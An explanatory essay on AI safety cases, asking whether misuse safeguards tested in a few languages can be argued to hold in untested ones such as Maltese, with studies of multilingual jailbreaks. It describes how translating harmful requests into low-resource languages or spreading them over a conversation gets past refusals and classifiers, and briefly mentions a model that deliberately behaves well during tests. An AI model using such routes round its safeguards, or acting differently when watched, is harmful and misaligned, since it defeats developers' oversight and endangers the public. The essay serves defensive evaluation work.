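# Generalization arguments and per-language testing in AI safety cases

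## Safety cases, safeguards and the languages left untested

A safety case is an organized argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft, and AI developers have begun to write them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models pose an added difficulty because people can address them in thousands of languages and developers test only a few. When a developer claims that its protections against misuse work for every user, it relies partly on tests and partly on a generalization argument, which is an inference from the languages it tested to the ones it did not. The alternative is a direct test, an evaluation in the language or dialect that the claim is about.

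### The parts of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Car manufacturing, health care and high-rise building safety have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. The standard definition, from the UK Ministry of Defence, requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a particular use of the system in a particular operating environment. The same chatbot operates in different environments when it is sold in Japan and in Malta, so evidence from one does not automatically count for the other.

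A common notation, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes, breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is data that supports a claim. An argument is the inference that connects the two, or that connects one claim to another. An invented example:

- Claim: the model does not help French-speaking users to build weapons.
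- Evidence: it refused 495 of 500 requests for such help in French.

The argument has to connect the evidence to the claim. The argument might be that the 500 requests resemble what real users would send, that the graders read the French answers correctly, and that the tested version is the one being sold. Safety engineers call the reason evidence supports a claim a warrant, and a specific doubt that would invalidate that inference a defeater. This argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety case for putting evidence directly under a claim with no argument between them. Putting "we tested seven languages" directly under "the model is safe for all users" would have the same fault.

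### Safeguards, and why language can affect each of them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a typical set. Refusal training teaches the assistant to follow written principles that forbid aiding large-scale harm. An input classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless, screens every request. An output classifier then screens the request and the answer together. Either classifier can block the exchange and log it. The developer also bans accounts, reports some users to the police, and adds newly found jailbreaks (prompts that bypass the safeguards) to the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this layering defence in depth. Developers combine several techniques because each one has limits.

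Refusal training uses examples, most of which are in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that safety training is rarely done in other languages, and then only in a handful with plentiful text. A model that has learned to refuse a request in English may not refuse the same request in Telugu.

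Classifiers have their own training data and therefore their own gaps. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, according to their developers. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the multilingual data behind such figures relies heavily on machine translation of English safety data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *BabelSafe* that translation often loses the local expressions and cultural meanings on which a safety judgement depends. In the African-language tests of *AfriGuard* (2026), some classifiers tended to miss harm and others tended to flag too much.

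Account monitoring that relies on the classifiers' logs has the same gaps. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the log has no entry for it, so nobody reviews the account and the developer gets no new example for the next round of training. Safeguards that back each other up in English can therefore fail together in a language that all of them handle badly.

### The model and the deployed product

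When harmful help gets through, the fault may lie in the model (the trained network) or in what the company has built around it. The deployed product adds the classifiers, the monitoring and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two releases from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same network with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale with stricter safeguards, while direct access to Mythos is limited to vetted users. On Anthropic's own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

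A test of the bare model leaves out the product's classifiers, so it may understate the protection that users get. If only the product is tested, a good classifier may hide a weak model, and a business that builds on the model without the classifier would lack that protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers around them or both. The Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately so that a developer can tell which to repair.

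### What a direct test consists of

A direct test needs prompts in the language, answers from the model, a judge to grade them and a rate that summarizes the grades. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AI safety institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia ran together in ten languages. They began with 699 English prompts in five categories, including violent crime, privacy and jailbreaking. Most of the prompts were meant to elicit harmful answers, but some were innocent. Human translators and translation software translated the prompts into nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, though some languages received only part of the set. Native speakers checked the wording. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, then answered the prompts.

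A third language model, the LLM judge, graded the answers. Human annotators graded them as well, and their verdict stood when they and the judge disagreed on whether an answer was acceptable. The annotators recorded separately whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, because an answer can be one without being the other. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning but still gave partial instructions for the harmful act.

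Most tests of this kind produce one of two figures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The harmless response rate is the share that the model refuses or answers safely. If the judge can classify every answer, the two add up to 100%. For example, a model that gives 12 harmful answers to 400 harmful requests has an attack success rate of 3% and a harmless response rate of 97%.

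Neither figure shows why a model's answers were harmful or harmless. A harmful answer can come from a weak model, an unusually hard prompt, a faulty translation or a mistake by the judge, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, object that a single success rate combines all of these. A harmless answer can come from a model that cannot follow the request, in which case no safeguard has worked. Vij and colleagues saw more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in better-resourced languages.

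Averaging across languages can also hide how poorly a model does in its weakest language. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* by reworking published harmlessness scores for ten languages. ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.6%, but scored only 62.6% in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 had a lower average, 82.2%, but never fell below 70.1% in any language. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3% and scored 18.4% in Bengali. All three models are long out of date, but a single multilingual average from any developer can still hide gaps like these.

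### How many languages go untested

Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 languages in use. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that most safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test prompts that researchers share, cover 10 to 20 of them. MultiJail and XSafety cover ten languages each, LinguaSafe covers 12, and M-ALERT covers five, all European. RTP-LX, a test of toxic content, is unusually broad with 28. Ethnologue also finds that 23 languages account for more than half the world's people, so a developer that picks 20 languages well may reach most of its customers and still leave over 99% of languages untested.

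Research covers even fewer languages. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and their workshops, excluded the 28% that were unrelated to language-model safety, and recorded which languages the others studied. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. The number of papers on English alone rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while the number of all other papers, including multilingual work, rose from 1 to 35. Smaller languages appeared mostly in large comparisons, with little discussion of any one language. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so a reader could easily mistake a finding about English for a finding about models in general.

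The review covers only papers found by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", and it stops at the end of 2024. Its authors chose these venues because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so the imbalance in the wider field may well be worse. They also examined published reports for 24 top-ranking models. Twenty of the models offered wide multilingual support, but only five reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

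### Resource levels

Researchers usually sort languages by resource level, meaning how much digital text and data exists for training and testing models. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference. It sorts languages into six classes based on counts of Wikipedia pages and labelled datasets (texts that people have annotated for some task). Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those classified, with about a billion speakers and virtually no data. Maltese is in class 2 with Irish, Zulu and Lao, which have a few labelled datasets and a research community that maintains them. Safety papers tend to reduce the scheme to high-, mid- and low-resource languages.

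A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how many AI models are available for it. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. They found no models for 2,171 languages, and the gap is growing. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. Occhini and colleagues caution that a listed model shows only that somebody made an effort for a language, and the model may be poor.

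### Why a list of languages is not a list of what to test

Even a test in all 7,164 languages would leave gaps, because people's everyday writing is less standardized than benchmark text. Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which spells Arabic with Latin letters, and Yong and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that behaved safely in standard Arabic script failed to do so in Arabizi. They cite similar failures for code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages or dialects in one message, which is common in much of the world.

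Labels such as "Chinese" or "Arabic" also cover varieties that differ considerably. Wu Chinese has around 80 million speakers and, in the count by Occhini and colleagues, ten models, but a test in Mandarin does not directly test Wu. Some benchmark makers have started to separate varieties. Zhao and colleagues list 13 "language settings" for 12 languages because they treat Canadian French separately. The Frontier Model Forum wants results broken down by dialect and script where these matter. The number of tests then grows quickly, since each language may have several dialects, more than one script and any number of mixtures.

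### The Maltese example

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model across the European Union and has tested its safeguards in seven languages. The seven include Arabic but not Maltese, even though Maltese is an official EU language.

Maltese descends from Arabic but uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed heavily from Italian, so which of the two it resembles more depends on how one counts. Micallef, Habash and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer from Related Languages*, cite a dictionary analysis that traces 52.5% of Maltese words to Italian or Sicilian, 32.4% to Arabic and 6.1% to English. But when they labelled 9,683 words and symbols from ordinary Maltese sentences, they found that 60% were of Arabic origin, because the small, frequent grammatical words are Arabic. Some words combine the two languages, such as *nispjegaw* ("we explain"), which adds an Arabic prefix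 and suffix to an Italian verb.

Maltese's kinship with Arabic may help a model less than one would expect. Multilingual models carry over less from a related language when its script is different, and Micallef and colleagues got their best results on four language-processing tasks by treating words according to their origin and respelling those from Arabic in Arabic letters. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 publicly available models on 11 Maltese tasks, and many scored close to zero on the tasks that required writing text. Exposure to Maltese in training mattered most. The models were small by 2026 standards, so a current commercial system may do much better, but Micallef and Borg could not establish whether the training data of commercially released models had included Maltese. Neither study measured refusals.

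The developer wants its safety case to claim that the safeguards work for users throughout the EU. It can test them directly in Maltese, or it can argue that they will hold in Maltese because they held in Arabic, the language Maltese comes from. But more words in the Maltese dictionary come from Italian and Sicilian than from Arabic, so judged by vocabulary, Italian would have been the better language to argue from.

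## The generalization argument and the standard a safety case sets for it

To claim that its safeguards work in Maltese, the developer in the example needs more than a related language that passed. It has to reason from seven test results to a language outside the seven, and that takes four premises:

1. The tests in the tested languages are valid, and the safeguard passes them.
2. The same safeguard operates in the untested language.
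3. The tested languages represent the untested one in the respects that matter.
4. Harms, uses and attackers in the untested language are not materially different.

Therefore, the remaining risk in the untested language is acceptable.

Risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so the conclusion does not require equal performance across languages. A safeguard can fail somewhat more often in Maltese than in Arabic and still leave an acceptable risk, provided the developer decided beforehand how much risk it would accept.

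### What each premise needs

Premise 1 needs sound tests and a pass mark that the developer fixed in advance. Any fault in a direct test, such as a judge that misreads Arabic, can defeat the premise. So can an average score that hides a failure in one of the seven languages. The tests must also have been run on the version on sale, because results from an older version are evidence about a different product.

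The developer can check premise 2 partly from engineering records, without running any tests. The records should cover what was in the input classifier's training data and whether refusal training included, for example, any Maltese. This matters because the same software can run on every request and still be useless for some of them. A classifier trained on no Maltese will still screen Maltese requests, but it may label them little better than chance. If a business builds on the model and leaves out the classifier, the premise is false for that business's users.

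Premise 3 is the hardest to support. Languages must be similar in the respects that determine whether a safeguard works: how well the model understands the language, how far its refusal training carries over, and whether the classifiers detect harmful wording. A shared ancestor language matters only if it correlates with similarity in these respects.

Premise 4 requires knowledge of Malta that no test in another language can supply. Abuse aimed at a Maltese group may use words with no counterpart in the Arabic test set. The small number of Maltese speakers does not limit the number of attackers, since anyone can use software to translate a request into Maltese.

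Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish deductive steps, in which the subclaims guarantee the claim above them, from inductive steps, in which they only support it. They want deductive steps wherever possible. When an argument relies on a list of cases, they ask for an extra claim that the list is complete, with its own evidence. Here that claim would be that no other difference between languages affects the risk. Evidence for that is hard to imagine, so the argument will probably stay inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps where nothing better is possible, but want the gap acknowledged and given special attention.

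### Five warrants, applied to Maltese

A developer could offer five different warrants for carrying its results over to Maltese.

One argument, which the developer has already tried with Arabic, is that an untested language is similar to a tested one. Its weakness is that similarity can be measured in many ways. Maltese is closer to Arabic by some measures and to Italian by others. A developer that chooses the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find a similar language that passed its tests. It should choose the measure first and show, on languages it has tested, that the measure predicts how safeguards perform.

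The developer could instead treat its seven languages as a sample, much as a pollster questions a thousand voters to learn about millions, but pollsters can generalize because they pick people at random. Developers tend to pick languages with many customers, plentiful text and available graders, and safeguards are most likely to work in those same languages. Such a sample tends to leave out languages like Maltese, which has little text and few speakers. Even if the developer picked languages at random, passing in all seven would not rule out failure in a third of all languages.

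The choice of test languages would matter less if a model converted every request into a common internal representation of its meaning and used it to decide whether to refuse. A test in Arabic would then exercise the same mechanism that handles Maltese. The developer would need evidence from inside the model that this mechanism exists and that Maltese requests reach it. If the model captures only part of a request's meaning, it may not detect that the request is harmful. This reasoning also covers only the model's own refusals, because the classifiers are separate networks.

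An earlier model's record is a stronger basis if the developer tested that model in Maltese and it passed. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers have checked a test oracle (the means of judging whether a test's outcome is correct) against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed slightly since then, the check shows nothing about the changed ones, and without further information Bloomfield and Rushby put its value as evidence at zero. A new chatbot may well write better Maltese than the old one, which would make its harmful answers more useful, and its safety training has probably changed too. The EU's rule on "similarly safe" models also raises the question of how much two models may differ.

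Finally, the developer can argue that the model is too weak in Maltese to do harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case, in contrast to a control safety case, which relies on safeguards. An inability case does not need premises 2 and 3, because a model that cannot help an attacker needs no safeguard. The near-zero scores that Micallef and Borg found on Maltese writing tasks would support such a case for the small models they tested. But a model may understand more Maltese than it can write, and an attacker can ask in Maltese for an answer in English.

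*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that developers who expect a model to be incapable may pick tasks that are too hard for it. A model that fails to write a polished Maltese essay may still be able to write a rough list of instructions. The warrant also no longer holds as soon as a new release improves the model's Maltese, and a developer cannot honestly use it while advertising Maltese as a supported language.

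### How safety engineers judge the step

The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out the parts of an everyday argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, Harry's birth in Bermuda supports the claim that he is a British subject. The warrant is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. The backing is the law behind the rule, and a rebuttal names an exception, such as having two foreign parents. By this standard, the fact that Maltese descends from Arabic still needs a warrant, such as "safeguards that hold in a language also hold in its descendants". The backing for that rule would have to be measurements on many pairs of related languages.

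Engineers usually draw such arguments as trees, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation. The second uses the terms "goal" for a claim, "strategy" for an argument step and "solution" for a piece of evidence. Both let developers record the reasons and assumptions behind a step, so a reviewer can see at once when a developer has left out the warrant.

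A well-organized argument tree may still be wrong, so engineers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. They have often done so without writing the doubts down, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). In eliminative argumentation, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes, engineers list their doubts and gain confidence as they remove them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a transcript in which the model gives bomb-making help in Maltese. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the judge having misread the Arabic answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the Arabic results may be sound but show little about Maltese, because the two languages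 use different scripts.

One way to measure confidence in an assurance case is to compare the number of resolved defeaters with the total, so that resolving nine out of ten gives more confidence than resolving five out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't show how much more. Even when nine out of ten are resolved, the remaining defeater may be the only one that matters.

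*Assurance 2.0* sets a stricter standard, which Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. The developer must have dealt with every doubt it has identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can stay if somebody has examined and accepted them. A developer could therefore release its model with a recorded doubt about Maltese if it had good reason to think the doubt was too small to matter. If it had never considered Maltese, it would fail the standard even if the safeguards happened to work in Maltese.

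Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence can tell a claim apart from its opposite. They cite a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim that compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, P(e | c), with how likely it would be if the claim were false, P(e | not c):

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The claim that the safeguards work in Maltese can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If the safeguards work in Maltese, the developer has a 90% chance of seeing passes in the seven languages it tested. If they fail in Maltese, it still has an 80% chance, since bigger languages often pass regardless. The measure comes to 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06, so the passes are close to worthless as evidence. A direct test that a working safeguard passes 90% of the time and a failing one 10% of the time scores 0.8. A good warrant brings the first score closer to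 the second by making it unlikely that the seven languages would pass while Maltese failed. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting real numbers into the formula, but the comparison is useful even with "high" and "low" instead.

Doubts about the individual premises also add up. If the four premises are independent and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure that all four hold. To be 95% sure of all four, it would need to be nearly 99% sure of each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a similar calculation for part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. Such figures are rough. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, all of which could produce implausible results.

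Offering more than one argument for the same claim can raise confidence in it, but much less so when the same problem would defeat all of them. For example, a safety case might argue that a model's refusals generalize to Maltese because Maltese is similar to Arabic and because the model uses a shared refusal mechanism across languages. These arguments are not independent, since both fail if the model has barely learned Maltese.

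### The Nimrod Review

The standard example of a safety case that went wrong is the one for the RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The safety case, completed in 2005, concluded that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression.

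The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers, and that nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part in it. The case left 40% of the identified risks open or not properly mitigated, including the fatal one.

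The mistake was partly one of logic. The team was supposed to find out whether the aircraft was safe, but its members already believed it was, so they had little reason to look hard for hazards. Haddon-Cave calls such safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, and warns that an elaborate diagram in Goal Structuring Notation can become one too. Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the danger had been there throughout. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) describes design changes that had put fuel near hot pipes since the 1960s, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that raised no alarm.

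A developer could make the same mistake with Maltese by citing two years of Maltese use without an incident, since its logs would also show no incidents if its classifiers had missed every harmful request. Results from the seven tested languages can encourage the same complacency, because a team that already believes its safeguards work in every language may take good results in Arabic as confirmation and never ask what would make Maltese different.

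*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends assigning the search for defeaters to people whose job is to find fault, first inside the company and then outside it. It compares this arrangement to a trial, in which the prosecution and defence are biased in opposite directions. For a claim about a particular language, the challengers should include people who speak it.

### How frontier AI safety cases treat generalization

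*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through a complete case for a hypothetical developer. Experts write harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered while the developer records how long that takes. The developer adds the time attackers would lose to account bans, then uses a mathematical model to convert the total into an estimate of risk. Longer delays lower the risk because they make a novice attacker more likely to give up before causing harm. If the estimated risk stays below a set threshold, the developer can release the assistant.

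The estimate holds only if real attackers need at least as much time per request as the red team. If the red team needs 40 hours and someone writing in Maltese needs one, the estimate is far too low. The safety case never mentions languages. Three of its claims could cover them, but each rests on an assumption.

One claim is that the requests are representative of what attackers would ask for, and the only evidence for it is "expert assessment". Another is that red-team members are more competent on average than novice attackers, because the developer hires them for their technical skill, pays them well for success and gives them at least the resources that attackers have. But hiring for technical skill doesn't ensure that red-team members can write in Maltese, for example, and a less skilled attacker who speaks it may succeed where an expert working in English fails.

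The red team may submit any input, so its members can try Maltese but are not required to. Paying them a bonus for each success gives some protection against their skipping it. They also have other AI models to translate for them, so they have good reason to try an obscure language if they suspect it is the quickest way to succeed.

The last of the three claims is that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will after release. The first evidence given is that "the distribution shift to deployment is small", meaning that real use will closely resemble the test. The evidence then rules out more exotic problems, such as a model that deliberately behaves well during tests. But a request in a language the red team never tried is a distribution shift, so for those languages the small shift is an assumption that a generalization argument would have to prove.

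The hypothetical developer also keeps testing after release and promises to fix serious weaknesses within a month. In one simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after someone discovers a universal jailbreak (a method that works on any request), so a fix within a month would be soon enough. But this is true only if the developer notices the weakness promptly, and a weakness in Maltese could go unnoticed from the day of release.

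According to the same work, when there are too many routes to harm to test, the developer can choose a task on which the safeguards are especially easy to evade. If attackers fail at that task, they will probably fail at others, though the developer has to justify the choice with evidence or expert judgement. For languages, that would mean testing the one in which the safeguards are weakest rather than those the customers use. It is difficult to know which language that is before testing it.

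Feakins and colleagues make a more basic objection, that frontier AI safety cases treat a system as safe because its developer tested it shortly before release and found no problems. Aircraft makers also test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but the safety case for an engine rests mainly on careful decisions throughout its design and manufacture. Without a record of such decisions, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what somebody has already decided.

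For Maltese, this would mean asking what the developer did to make the safeguards work, as well as what it found in testing. It might have added Maltese examples to the refusal training, for instance, or had Maltese speakers review the classifier's training data. The comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engine maker can calculate in advance how much stress a blade will bear, while nobody can calculate from a list of training data how a model will respond in Maltese. A record of careful development would support the generalization argument, but the developer would still need to run tests.

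### Recording the warrants and defeaters

A method from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, makes it harder to lose track of such assumptions. They write each warrant as a numbered claim of its own, attached to the step it justifies, so that a critic can challenge it directly. They then list the defeaters in a table with the target, status and severity of each. When they withdraw a warrant, its entry stays in the table with a note of what replaced it. An invented table for the Maltese argument might begin like this:

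| Target | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: the Arabic test is valid | The LLM judge may have misread Arabic answers | Resolved: native speakers regraded a sample | Low |
| Premise 2: the input classifier works in Maltese | Its training data may contain no Maltese | Open: waiting for the supplier's records | High |
| Warrant 3.1: results in Arabic carry over to Maltese | The scripts differ, and models transfer less across scripts | Open | High |
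| Warrant 3.2: the model is too weak in Maltese to do harm | Users can ask in Maltese for an answer in English | Sustained: warrant withdrawn | Low, since the case no longer relies on it |
| Premise 4: attackers are not materially different | Attackers anywhere can translate requests into Maltese | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |

Barrett and colleagues also provide questions for detecting a case that looks consistent only because it omits awkward facts. One is whether the case looks consistent only because its makers narrowed the system's boundary. A developer could do this by taking Maltese off its list of supported languages while the chatbot still answered in Maltese. This would remove the doubt from the table without reducing the risk to users.

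### Who has to prove what

Suppose the developer has resolved every other entry, and a critic then adds that nobody has tested Maltese. Whether this entry alone blocks the claim depends on who has the burden of proof.

On the stricter view, a safety claim is unproven for any language that hasn't been tested. The developer is claiming safety, so it has to supply the evidence, and critics don't have to show that anything is wrong. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to stress that they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety", though the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* is similarly strict about defeaters. If an investigation can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. An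 unresolved doubt about Maltese would then leave the developer's claim about the whole EU unsupported.

The opposing view is that a doubt needs a specific reason. Nobody has tested thousands of languages, most dialects or any future slang, so if a lack of testing were reason enough, no general-purpose chatbot could have a sound safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby require only that no credible doubt remain, and they warn that excessive caution fills safety cases with unnecessary evidence and can lead to the rejection of good systems. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* likewise warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies.

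For Maltese the two views lead to the same verdict, because there are specific reasons for doubt. The language has little training data, its script differs from that of its nearest tested relative, and models have scored much worse on safety in some other languages, such as Bengali. The views differ on a language like Portuguese, if the developer has passed sound tests in Spanish, French and Italian. The strict view still requires the developer to test Portuguese, while under the other view the critic first has to say what might go wrong in Portuguese that did not go wrong in the other three.

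The standard should also depend on how severe the harm is. Engineering standards already grade systems by how much assurance they need, and regulators of chemicals and medicines accept inference in place of a test only under set conditions. A developer might reasonably use Spanish test results to claim that its model will not insult people in Portuguese. A stricter rule is easier to defend for help with biological weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic.

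## What tests across languages have found and how far they can be trusted

How far a developer can argue from one language to another depends partly on how often safeguards have carried over in practice. In the first tests, safeguards worked less well in other languages than in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the requests got past its refusals in English, while 79% did in at least one of four low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues introduced MultiJail, a set of just over 300 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to under 1% of them in English and to about 10% on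 average in the other languages.

### Newer models

Many newer models no longer show such a gap on the same prompts. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or 2026, and collected 81,900 answers. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and to 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The gap varied widely from model to model:

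| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, compared with high-resource ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8B) | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

A developer that cited the average as proof that safeguards now carry over would be right about GPT-5.2 and badly wrong about Llama 3.1.

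Lee and colleagues describe the overall gap of 2.3 points as statistically insignificant (p = 0.24). That is surprising given the size of the test, because the gap would be more than six times its standard error if every answer counted as a separate observation. The result makes more sense if each model counts as one observation. There are only 13 models, and their gaps differ so much that the average is a poor predictor of the next model's gap.

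MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so the training data of newer models may include its prompts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this kind of contamination is harder to detect in multilingual tests, most of which are translations of older English ones. A model trained on the English original may do well on the translation too, and its score would then overstate how well its safeguards carry over to other languages.

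Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, got similar results with human graders. They sent 47 MultiJail prompts to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). But when they spread a request over a conversation, the models gave harmful answers 53% to 84% of the time in English and 42% to 71% of the time in Kiswahili. A developer that tests only single messages may therefore find its model equally safe in every language because the test is too easy.

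English is not always the safest language. The main test by Lee and colleagues has 1,235 tasks about weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive information, which professional translators put into Korean. On a 0-to-100 scale that weights harmful content by severity, 14 models scored about 10 points lower (safer) in Korean than in English. For chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the difference was about 8 points. Part of the difference came from disguises around the requests, such as role-play. When Lee and colleagues removed these, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe in Korean than in English. They also cite research in which some frontier models failed more often in English than in lower-resource languages.

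Reviews can make the evidence look more settled than it is. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), for example, describes a body of work that consistently finds weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. But part of that evidence is the 79% figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

### Seventy-nine languages

Ten languages is a small sample, and a test of many more gave less reassuring results. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure was the bypass rate, which is the share of harmful requests answered safely in English that the same model answered unsafely after translation. Averaged over languages, this rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

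The bypass rate counts only requests that the model answered safely in English, which separates the effect of translation from general weakness. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 30 of 100 requests in Zulu, so their overall Zulu scores are the same. The first also failed on the same 30 in English, so an attacker gains nothing by translating them, and its bypass rate is zero. The second answered all 100 safely in English, so its bypass rate is 30%.

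A bypass rate needs a baseline because models do not always answer the same request in the same way. If a model gives unsafe answers to a random 20% of requests in every language, it will fail in Zulu on 20% of the requests it answered safely in English. Its bypass rate is then 20%, although the language made no difference. Real failures are less random, since some requests are harder to refuse than others, but chance will still account for part of any bypass rate. Sending the same requests in English a second time would show how large that part is.

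This may partly explain why Migone's figures look so much worse than Lee and colleagues'. A 22% bypass rate does not mean a 22-point gap between English and other languages. The choice of languages probably matters too, because many of Migone's 78 languages have far less digital text than Bengali or Swahili.

Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all ten models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports figures from what appears to be an earlier version of the study, which used machine-translated prompts, an automated grader and more than 210,000 answers. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Zulu and Yoruba) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 20% of answers in the Indo-European languages were unsafe, about 29% to 32% would be unsafe in the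 other two families. Word order, the only grammatical feature analyzed, made no meaningful difference. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

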